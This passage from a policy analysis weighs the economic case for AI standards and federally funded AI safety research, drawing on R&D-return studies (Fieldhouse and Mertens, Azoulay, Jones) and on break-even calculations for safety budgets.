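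These results show that sharing a standard has value, but they don't show that a country benefits from writing it. American exporters would still save money if Britain or Japan wrote a good AI test and everyone accepted it. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) provides some evidence that influence over standards matters. Drawing on surveys of companies about international product standards, the book argues that European firms had more success than American ones because Europe's national standards bodies were better organized to represent them.

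The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which two global standards organizations, ISO and IEC, set up in 2017. An American organization runs its secretariat, but its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei, and its first meeting was in Beijing. It is therefore hard to tell from positions alone which country is ahead. In December 2023 ISO and IEC published the committee's standard on how organizations should manage AI, and companies can now pay auditors to certify that they follow it.

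Chinese companies have also been active at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing face recognition standards there. American officials worry that such standards could suit Chinese products and make surveillance seem routine. Matheny asked Congress to give NIST enough resources to participate fully in SC 42. Full participation would cost little compared with most ways of promoting exports, since it mainly requires experts' time and travel.

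Standards can't remove every obstacle to the adoption of American AI abroad. A foreign hospital that knows about the US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable may worry about losing access to American models, however well they score on tests. American AI also has to compete on price with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download for free.

### The burden on small firms

Critics fear that standards will help large companies at the expense of small ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, generally supports voluntary standards for AI but warns against requiring audits and impact assessments by law. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argues more broadly that big companies use regulation to protect themselves from start-ups.

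If a certificate costs $200,000 a year, a start-up with $2 million in annual sales spends 10 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $2 billion spends only 0.01 percent. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to standards-writing meetings. If these companies write the tests around their own products, a start-up with a different and perhaps better approach may fail them.

Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Texas already gives companies a legal defense if they follow NIST's AI guidance, which encourages them to use it without requiring it. Requirements can be expensive to meet. Government auditors reported in 2024 that cloud companies and agencies had estimated the cost of an authorization under FedRAMP, the federal program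 for approving cloud services, at tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

Customers could have a similar effect without any law. De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified AI system trusted an uncertified one less. If that happens in real markets, a start-up that can't afford certification could lose customers when larger rivals get certified, even if its product is just as safe.

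Supporters reply that small firms suffer more when there is no common standard. If a start-up sells to 20 hospitals and each requires its own $15,000 security review, the start-up spends $300,000. A $200,000 certificate that all 20 accepted would save it $100,000. Large companies can also rely on their reputations to reassure buyers, while an unknown company may need a good result on an independent test to be considered.

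The early American car industry supports this reply. Around 1910, small carmakers that bought parts from outside suppliers led the effort to standardize part sizes, which cut the number of types of lock washer from 800 to 16. Ford, which could set its own specifications, needed common sizes much less. But these standards made parts cheaper, whereas a safety certificate adds a cost that a firm recovers only if customers care about the certificate.

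The effect on small companies depends largely on who pays for the test. NIST doesn't charge developers to enter its face recognition tests, so a small company can compare itself with the leaders at little cost. A federally funded public test of AI agents could work the same way, which would make it easier for new firms to compete. If NIST only wrote the standard and left each company to hire a private auditor, small firms would have more reason to object.

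## What economists have measured about publicly funded research

Economists know much more about the returns to federal research in general than about the returns to AI measurement or safety research. The most ambitious recent study implies that each dollar of nondefense research eventually adds about $7 to American output. Advocates often cite such figures to argue for AI programs, but the figures come mainly from space, medical and basic research. None of the main studies covers NIST, and NIST's studies of its own projects have separate problems.

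*Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), Innovation Growth Lab's review of the evidence, reports "little consensus", even for research in general, on how large the benefits are or how to measure spillovers (benefits to people who didn't pay for the research).

### Promising fields get more money

Agencies try to fund fields that are about to succeed, so a field's later success doesn't prove that the money caused it. Suppose an agency gives $10 million to a promising field and nothing to a stagnant one. Over the next decade, companies take out 50 patents in the first field and 10 in the second. If the promising field would have produced 45 patents without the grants, the grants added only 5, at $2 million each. An economist who simply compared the two fields would credit the grants with 40 patents, at $250,000 each.

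The effect of public grants is especially hard to isolate in AI, because the advances that attracted public money also attracted private investors, students and computing power. The field would therefore have progressed quickly with or without the grants.

Economists get around this problem by looking for changes in funding that were unrelated to a field's prospects. They also have to choose between two kinds of study, as Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. A study of one program can establish cause fairly well, but that program may not be typical. The alternative is to calculate the effect of research across the whole economy, usually without separating government research from private research.

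### Fifteen years after a budget change

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, since revised), Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to do both. They studied the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the NSF from 1947 to 2019. They used budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to work out why Congress made each of 257 large changes to those budgets. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra NIH money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

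They then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change. Their main measure was total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labor and capital can't explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technological progress. They controlled for earlier productivity growth, private research and the stock prices of high-tech firms to avoid crediting the government with progress that would have happened anyway.

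For nondefense research, a budget increase that raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Productivity changed little for several years, and the effect was clearest 8 to 15 years after the budget increase. Some of the effect seemed to come from schools, roads and other infrastructure that states and cities built in the meantime. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated a return of 171 percent a year, so an extra dollar in the research stock added $1.71 to annual output. The 95 percent confidence interval is 107 to 222 percent.

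Research also goes out of date, so keeping an extra dollar in the stock means paying for new research every year. The value of each dollar spent is:

value per dollar = ρ / (r + δ)

Here ρ is the annual return (1.71), r is the discount rate (0.07) and δ is the share of the research that becomes obsolete each year (0.16). The result is $7.43. The Congressional Budget Office calculated a similar figure, $7.60, in 2025. Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimate that the research would pay for itself in the long run if the government collected at least 9 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output, well below what it usually collects.

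This is the best evidence that federal research raises productivity, but it depends heavily on the space race. NASA accounts for most of the extra spending after a typical nondefense increase. Leaving out NASA's budget changes gives a similar return, 160 percent, but the interval widens to 62–401 percent. Excluding the years around 1960 also makes the result much less certain. Fieldhouse and Mertens caution that future returns may differ because the estimate is an average since the 1940s.

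Their estimates have also come down. The first version gave a range of 150 to 300 percent, which the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) repeated. The current version gives 140 to 210 percent.

They found no clear long-run benefit from defense research. That could be because the military keeps many results secret, because it pays for more development than basic science, or because the benefits take more than 15 years to appear. The finding matters for AI because DARPA supports some of the same work as the NSF.

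### Lucky grants and drug patents

The effects of public funding are easier to isolate in medical research, because the NIH generally funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so luck largely determines which of them get funded. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used that luck to estimate how grants affect patenting by drug and biotechnology companies.

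Suppose two areas of medical research each have 10 grant applications near the funding cutoff. On average 5 would win in each area, but by chance one area gets 7 grants and the other gets 3. At the average grant size of $1.6 million, the first area receives $6.4 million more than the second. If its research later leads to more patents, the extra money is the likely reason.

Azoulay and colleagues made this comparison across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private patents, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 5.4. An early version of the study estimated a gain of 3.1 patents, according to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015). There is good evidence that the grants increased patenting, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

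More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. An agency that looked only for the intended uses of its research would therefore miss most of the benefit, and evaluators of AI grants could make the same mistake if they looked only for safety products.

By one estimate, the stock market values a drug patent at about $11.2 million. At that price, the 2.7 patents would be worth about $30 million to the companies that own them, or three times the amount of the grants. Azoulay and colleagues think this is probably an upper bound on the private value, though the value to patients could be greater. Patents are a much poorer measure of NIST's AI work, because NIST publishes test methods for anyone to use.

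Fleming, Greene and colleagues counted patents that the government had funded, or that cited government-backed patents or papers. These made up 28.2 percent of patents in 2017, up from about 20 percent in 1997, according to ITIF (2020). In chemistry and metallurgy the share was close to 60 percent, and patents that relied on federal research also tended to be more important by measures such as later citations, according to Fox Business' *Corporate innovations relying more on government funding, study finds*.

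These figures show how widely companies use federal research, but not what would have happened without it. A patent may cite a paper because it was essential to the invention, because it was convenient to cite, or because a lawyer added it. The 28 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many inventions would disappear if the government stopped funding research.

### Does public money replace private money?

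Azoulay and colleagues also checked for crowding out by counting all company patents in each subject area, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work. The total rose by at least as much as the number of patents citing the funded research did, so increases at some companies more than offset any cutbacks at others.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, studied private research spending directly, using data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. They relied on changes in military budgets, because when a country increases defense research for strategic reasons, industries that usually receive a large share of it, such as aerospace, get more money whatever their commercial prospects. In a 2019 draft, they reported that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same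 industry or firm. The extra private research also raised productivity.

One weakness is that military buildups bring orders for weapons as well as research contracts, and a company expecting large orders might do more research without a grant. The effect also may not last. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that each extra dollar of defense research capital was associated with up to 85 cents more private research capital after about five years, but later with a fall of up to 88 cents. For nondefense research, the private increase never exceeded 20 cents per federal dollar. There is little sign, then, that public research replaces private research overall, but the nondefense figure doesn't support claims that every federal dollar attracts several private dollars.

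Higher spending also doesn't necessarily mean more research. It takes years to train a scientist, so when the government suddenly spends more, employers bid up the pay of existing scientists. Suppose an agency raises its budget by 10 percent and scientists' pay rises by 4 percent as a result. The agency can then employ only about 6 percent more scientists (1.10 / 1.04). Companies also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may employ fewer scientists.

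Goolsbee (1998) found this effect in American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. This problem most clearly affects studies that measure success by money spent, such as the one on private research budgets. Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid much of it by measuring productivity. They also found that the number of researchers rose by up to 0.5 percent in the years after an increase in nondefense research funding, so higher pay didn't absorb all the money.

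### When federal funding falls

In 2004 the government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. Skeptics could make the same argument for cutting AI safety grants today. Babina, He and colleagues open *Cutting the Innovation Engine* with this episode and study what happens to researchers after such cuts.

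They used payroll records for research grants at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, linked to tax records, patents and medical publications. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding temporarily fell by 40 percent or more, then compared about 18,000 people in fields with and without such cuts. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the cuts caused the later differences:

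- The chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80 percent of its average, with the largest effect among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.
- Publications fell by about 15 percent, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential.
- The chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to receive fewer citations.

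A change in who paid for the research helps explain the rise in patents. In fields that had private funding, that funding rose by 29 percent, which made up for part of the federal cut. Companies usually want to own the results of research they pay for. Of the company-owned patents in the sample, more than 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the research. Federal grants leave researchers much freer to publish their work or start a business with it.

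The cuts would have looked like a success if judged by patents alone. In AI safety too, company money may keep a professor's laboratory open but make the results harder for other firms to use. The start-up figure deserves some caution because few researchers start a high-tech company in any given year, so it probably depends on a small number of cases.

A much larger cut came after 1970, when the Defense Department reduced its funding for university research by nearly two-thirds within a few years. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that universities then employed fewer scientists and trained fewer PhDs in the affected fields. Many young scientists moved to industry, and some became more likely to patent. But science-based innovation appears to have declined overall in related technologies, and the American lead in those fields shrank. The cuts eventually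 hurt the military too, because fewer new PhDs went to work for defense companies.

Nobody can yet measure the full effect of the cuts and delays that began in 2025, since the productivity gains in the postwar data took about eight years to become clear. Economists have instead projected the effects from older evidence:

- The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites an estimate that cuts at the NIH would reduce Americans' future health by an amount worth $8 trillion. This puts a price on longer and healthier lives, so it isn't a forecast of lost output.
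- Economists at American University estimated in 2025 that a permanent 25 percent cut in public research spending would eventually make the economy 3.8 percent smaller, similar to the fall in the Great Recession.
- Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked in 2025 what would have happened if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing at least one paper from a grant that would probably have been lost. For only about 12 percent of the drugs did such papers make up at least a quarter of the citations.

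The projections assume deep and lasting cuts, and Congress has so far rejected the deepest ones. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) point out that earlier efforts to reduce the deficit mostly cut defense research and largely spared the rest. Cuts to nondefense research could therefore do more economic damage than those earlier efforts did.

### Training researchers

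Patent studies don't measure training, which is one of the main things that grants pay for. In Babina and colleagues' sample, 43 percent of the people were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or research scientists, and 16 percent were faculty. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that a 1 percent increase in the government's stock of research, when funded by nondefense budgets, raised the number of new science and engineering PhDs by more than 1 percent after about 10 years.

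Many of these people take what they have learned to companies. In 2015 Nikolas Zolas and colleagues linked grant records from eight universities to Census Bureau data on people who received doctorates between 2009 and 2011. Almost 40 percent of those who had worked on funded research went into industry, where they were unusually likely to join large, high-paying workplaces in technology and professional services. The figure covers students on federal and other grants, and it does not measure how many would have trained without federal money.

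The share is higher in AI. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41 percent in 2011. The main commercial result of an NSF safety grant may therefore be a student who learns to test models rigorously and then does it at an AI company. That benefit could be considerable even if the company never reads the professor's papers. But as more graduates leave for industry, universities have a harder time finding people to teach the next group.

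Julia Lane, Jason Owen-Smith and Bruce Weinberg proposed in *Nature* in 2024 that governments trace AI grants through the people they fund. An analyst would identify grants for AI research, use university payroll records to list everyone paid from those grants, and then use employment records to see which firms hired those people and how the firms performed. Much of the data already exists, since Babina and colleagues used the same kind of payroll records.

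This would be a better way to follow NSF safety grants than counting patents, but it would miss most of NIST's work, because NIST's own employees do it. It also wouldn't show causation by itself, since firms that are already successful can afford to hire the best graduates. A useful study might compare students on safety grants with other AI students from the same departments, and check whether the firms that hired them started using better tests. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

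### Benefits that go abroad

Other countries gain a lot from American research. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in American research budgets with later changes in productivity in 69 foreign countries from 1980 to 2019. When American research budgets rose by an amount equal to 1 percent of the federal research stock, foreign productivity rose by about 1 percent over the next 12 years.

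The gain peaked at about 1.8 percent in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at 0.7 percent in member countries. This is evidence that countries can benefit without strong research of their own. De Souza and colleagues suggest that poorer countries benefit by importing American machinery, medicines and software, and by skipping older technologies, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines.

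They calculate that the United States captures at most about half of the productivity benefits of its nondefense research. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on how well economists can measure productivity in 69 countries. The $7.43 counts only American output, so it is already the American share, and the world as a whole gains roughly twice as much.

De Souza and colleagues found no sign that other countries did less research when the United States did more, and foreign companies and universities did slightly more. Supporters of CAISI often argue that its work will keep America ahead in AI. But if competitors gain as much as American firms do, the research can make everyone richer without widening the American lead.

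### A figure for a $55 million program

An advocate could use the estimate of $7.43 per dollar to value the $55 million that Congress set aside for AI at NIST in 2026:

$55 million × 7.43 = about $409 million

The confidence interval for the annual return would run from about $256 million to $531 million. This estimate is unreliable, even though it looks cautious and scientific.

The calculation uses no information about AI, testing or NIST, so it would give the same answer for any $55 million of nondefense research, including a project that failed completely. The return it uses is an average for the nondefense research of four much larger agencies (NASA, the NIH, the NSF and the Energy Department). The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about that average, not the risk that the return on NIST's AI work is very different from it.

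The $7.43 is also an average over all of that research, while Congress has to decide on additional funding. Clancy treats average and marginal returns as separate questions in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. If an agency funds its best projects first, an increase will pay for weaker ones. NIST also struggles to hire people for the AI work it already has.

AI tests also go out of date faster than most research. If the program lost half of its value each year instead of 16 percent, the same formula would give 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.50), or $3 per dollar, and the total would fall to $165 million. This lower figure is no more reliable, because it still assumes a return of 171 percent, which nobody has measured for AI tests.

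The most serious problem is that NIST appears to have taken some of the $55 million from other measurement work. If that work would have earned the same return as the AI work, moving the money gained the country nothing. No published study compares the two returns.

### Why AI may be different

Private spending on AI is so much larger than public spending that some published results give absurd answers when applied to it. Moretti and colleagues found that 10 percent more public research money brings at least 5 percent more private money. Ten percent of NIST's $55 million is $5.5 million, while 5 percent of the $285.9 billion that investors put into American AI in 2025 is about $14 billion, so each extra federal dollar would attract about $2,600. The result came from industries and firms where public funding was large enough to affect what companies did, and it can't apply to such a small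 share.

A small sum can still matter if it pays for something companies need and can't easily buy, but computing power isn't a good use of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.5 million on computing and infrastructure every 35 minutes, as much as the largest grants in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program provide over four years. Academic researchers can still do useful work on theory, statistics and smaller models, but a modest increase in grants won't let them repeat the largest companies' experiments.

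Experienced staff are scarce as well, so Goolsbee's warning about pay applies strongly to a field with perhaps 600 full-time technical researchers. If funders increased their spending on senior researchers by 20 percent while the number of those researchers grew by 5 percent, average pay would rise by about 14 percent (1.20 / 1.05). Much of the new money would go to people already in the field. A researcher who left a company's safety team for a federally funded laboratory might do more open work there, but the country wouldn't have gained a researcher. Grants for graduate students avoid much of this problem because they add people to the field after several years.

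AI findings also spread much faster than the discoveries in most of these studies. A drug company may need a decade to turn a paper into a product, while an AI developer can try a new training method within weeks of reading about it. The economic benefits could therefore come sooner, which would make them worth more today. But American companies get less of a head start, because a developer in China or France can download the same paper on the same day.

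Some of that leakage is welcome in safety research. American companies may be running foreign models that attackers can easily hijack, and a dangerous model released anywhere can be used against Americans. Federal research that helps foreign developers fix such problems protects people in the United States, even though it does not make American firms more competitive.

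## How large a safety research budget would pay for itself

Nobody can yet predict the return on AI safety research, but it is fairly easy to calculate how large the benefit must be to cover a program's cost, which is called break-even analysis. For example, a $10 billion program breaks even if it removes 2 percent of an expected loss of $500 billion. The program could fail to break even despite this seemingly modest target, because the expected loss could be far smaller than $500 billion and the research might not remove any of it.

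### The break-even condition

A program pays for itself if:

C ≤ r × L + A

C is the program's cost. L is the expected loss from AI accidents and misuse without the program, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up. The program removes a share r of that loss. A is any extra gain because people adopt safer AI sooner. Solving for r gives the share the program must remove to break even:

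r = (C − A) / L

With a program cost of $10 billion and an expected loss of $500 billion, r is 10/500, or 2 percent, if adoption doesn't change. Ten billion dollars is about 180 times the minimum that Congress set for AI at NIST in 2026, and more than the NSF's entire budget.

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND took this approach in October 2025. According to RAND, they asked "what must be true" for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. RAND followed in March 2026 with *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, which covers a national research program.

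The inputs are mostly judgments, so it matters who chooses them. RAND uses operating income and philanthropic gifts to fund its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which studies the effects of very advanced AI. RAND says its donors, which have included the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, have no influence over its findings.

### Which input decides the answer

The table shows the share of the expected loss that a program would have to remove.

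| Expected loss | $5 billion program | $10 billion program | $20 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| $500 billion | 1 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| $5 trillion | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |

Doubling the program's cost or halving the expected loss doubles the share of that loss the program must remove to pay for itself. Congress controls the cost, but reasonable people could disagree about the expected loss by a factor of 100 or more. If a $10 trillion disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $500 billion, and a $10 billion program has to remove 2 percent of it. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion, and the program has to remove 20 percent.

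The timing of the loss matters less. If the $500 billion loss came 10 years from now, it would be worth about $254 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, and the required share would rise from 2 to 3.9 percent.

Faster adoption could lower the required share. If the program brought forward by one month new uses of AI worth $60 billion a year, the gain would be $5 billion, and the required share would fall to 1 percent. But the evidence that safety work speeds up adoption is weak, and an analyst could easily count the same benefit twice. If the expected loss already includes the setback to American AI that Matheny feared from a major accident, avoiding that setback can't also count as faster adoption.

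The share of the loss that a program must remove to break even is an average over success and failure. A program with a 1 in 10 chance of removing 20 percent of the loss removes 2 percent on average, so it breaks even, although it will probably achieve nothing. Only reductions beyond what companies would have achieved with their own money count toward the share.

Breaking even is also a low standard. If other federal research returns about $7.43 per dollar, as the postwar average suggests, a $10 billion safety program would have to prevent about $74 billion in losses to match that return. That is about 15 percent of $500 billion.

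### The cost of ordinary accidents

A real accident can help show whether a $500 billion loss is plausible. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites estimates that the outage cost American firms more than $5 billion, and about $13 billion worldwide. AI didn't cause it, but a faulty AI agent could cause a similar one. If each such outage cost $5 billion, a $10 billion program would have to prevent two to pay for itself, and it would take about 100 to reach $500 billion in losses.

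Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee every way that failures will combine. If that is true of AI, research on prevention can't eliminate all losses from accidents.

Jackson thinks countries should try to maximize AI's net benefit, meaning its gains minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. In the paper's four scenarios, the gains are always large, but the costs range from small to much larger than the gains. Jackson also shows how a country that gets advanced AI second could end up ahead if its accidents cost 5 percent less.

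Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI. The leader loses $90 billion a year to accidents, which leaves $10 billion. The second country starts three years later but loses 5 percent less to accidents, or $85.5 billion, which leaves $14.5 billion. Its running total overtakes the leader's in the leader's tenth year. But if accidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, losing 5 percent less saves the second country $0.5 billion a year, and catching up takes more than 500 years.

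The result holds only if accidents cost almost as much as AI is worth, or more. Jackson chose the 5 percent for illustration and assumes costs stay constant. Even if accidents are that expensive, it wouldn't follow that the government should spend the money on safety research. Jackson's strategy is mostly about how people deploy AI and how well they recover when it fails. A backup system for a hospital might prevent more damage than a grant to a computer scientist, and the same budget would have to fund both.

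### Extinction and the value of life

If the possible losses include human extinction, a very small reduction in risk can justify a large budget. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so a $10 billion program breaks even if it prevents 1,000 deaths on average. If a disaster would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the program would break even by lowering the probability of that disaster by about 3 in a million.

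No experiment could detect such a small change, so a supporter of almost any safety project could claim it without being proved wrong. Analysts should therefore also report the break-even share calculated without extinction, to show whether the program would pay for itself by preventing lesser accidents.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, addresses a different question. Break-even analysis takes a program's size as given, while Jones, an economist at Stanford, looks for the best amount to spend, the point at which another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. The main equation is:

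s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180 ($10 million / $56,000).

Jones first tries deliberately low values, 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States. The calculation counts only people alive today, not future generations.

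The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over the next decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for 10 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 to 29.5 percent. The lowest comes from assuming that spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and the highest comes from placing some value on future generations.

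Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 33 percent chance that spending nothing is right.

The baseline figure of 15.8 percent of GDP looks too high even under Jones's assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending that share for 10 years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. In the introduction, Jones suggests paying just 5 to 10 percent of income a year to avoid the 1 percent risk entirely. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit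 of 10 years of spending with the cost of one year.

If so, correcting it reverses the baseline result. The best amount to spend would be zero, because even the first dollars, which do the most good, would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk above roughly 2.5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates would still have reason to spend heavily, but their case would depend on a survey of opinions and an assumed effect of spending.

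### Does the research reduce losses?

Jones assumed a plausible value for the effectiveness of spending, without measurements to support it. Gan's model of how a developer divides its computing power has a similar limitation. It assumes that safety research builds knowledge that reduces danger, so it can't show that the research does so. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. These are reductions of about a third or more, far above the 2 percent in the break-even example.

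Better evidence on the other main input, the expected loss, may be easier to get. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have little past data, but several independent estimates would at least show how much the experts disagree.

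### How fast the field could absorb the money

Break-even analysis also assumes that someone can spend the money well. Spread over five years, $10 billion is $2 billion a year, which would support 4,000 researchers if each costs $500,000 a year, including pay, computing and overhead. The field had about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, after doubling in three years. At that rate, it would reach 4,000 in about eight years, and a funder who paid for every researcher would spend only about $2.5 billion in the first five years.

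New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, proposes a sum closer to that, $1.5 billion over five years, but only for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Fewer researchers work on this approach than on AI safety as a whole, so hiring could still be a problem.

Experts in neighboring fields such as computer security could switch to AI safety faster than universities can train new people, but the country would then lose their previous work. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the NIH likewise hires capable scientists for marginal or useless research when they could have worked on effective private projects. This criticism is too harsh as a general verdict, since NIH grants have also led to private patents, but the risk is greater when a budget grows faster than the supply of good proposals.

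A sudden funding increase can also cause problems when it ends. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it level off. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories while the budget was growing, and the success rate for grant applications fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to 20 percent in 2006. A safety program that grew steadily for 10 years would probably achieve more than one that spent the same amount in 3 years.

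A research program can spend money much faster on computing than on hiring. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, $10 billion would last a little over five months. AI may also let each researcher do more. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code for the model of safety spending. Even so, somebody has to choose the right experiments and check the results.

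### Who should spend it

The required 2 percent is the same whether NIST, the NSF, DARPA or a private company does the research. Agencies would differ in how much of the loss they could remove, but the calculation can't show which would do best. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* acknowledges that the field still can't answer basic questions about what research spending produces, including how it compares with the alternatives.

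The money also doesn't have to come from taxpayers. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls public grants essential but suggests that compulsory insurance could help too. If AI companies had to buy cover from an insurer they owned together, they would in effect fund safety research jointly, and none could leave the cost to its rivals. But an insurer has reason to fund research only if the research reduces the claims it would have to pay. It would have little reason to spend more on preventing disasters that cost far more than its policies covered, so research on the worst risks would probably still need public money.
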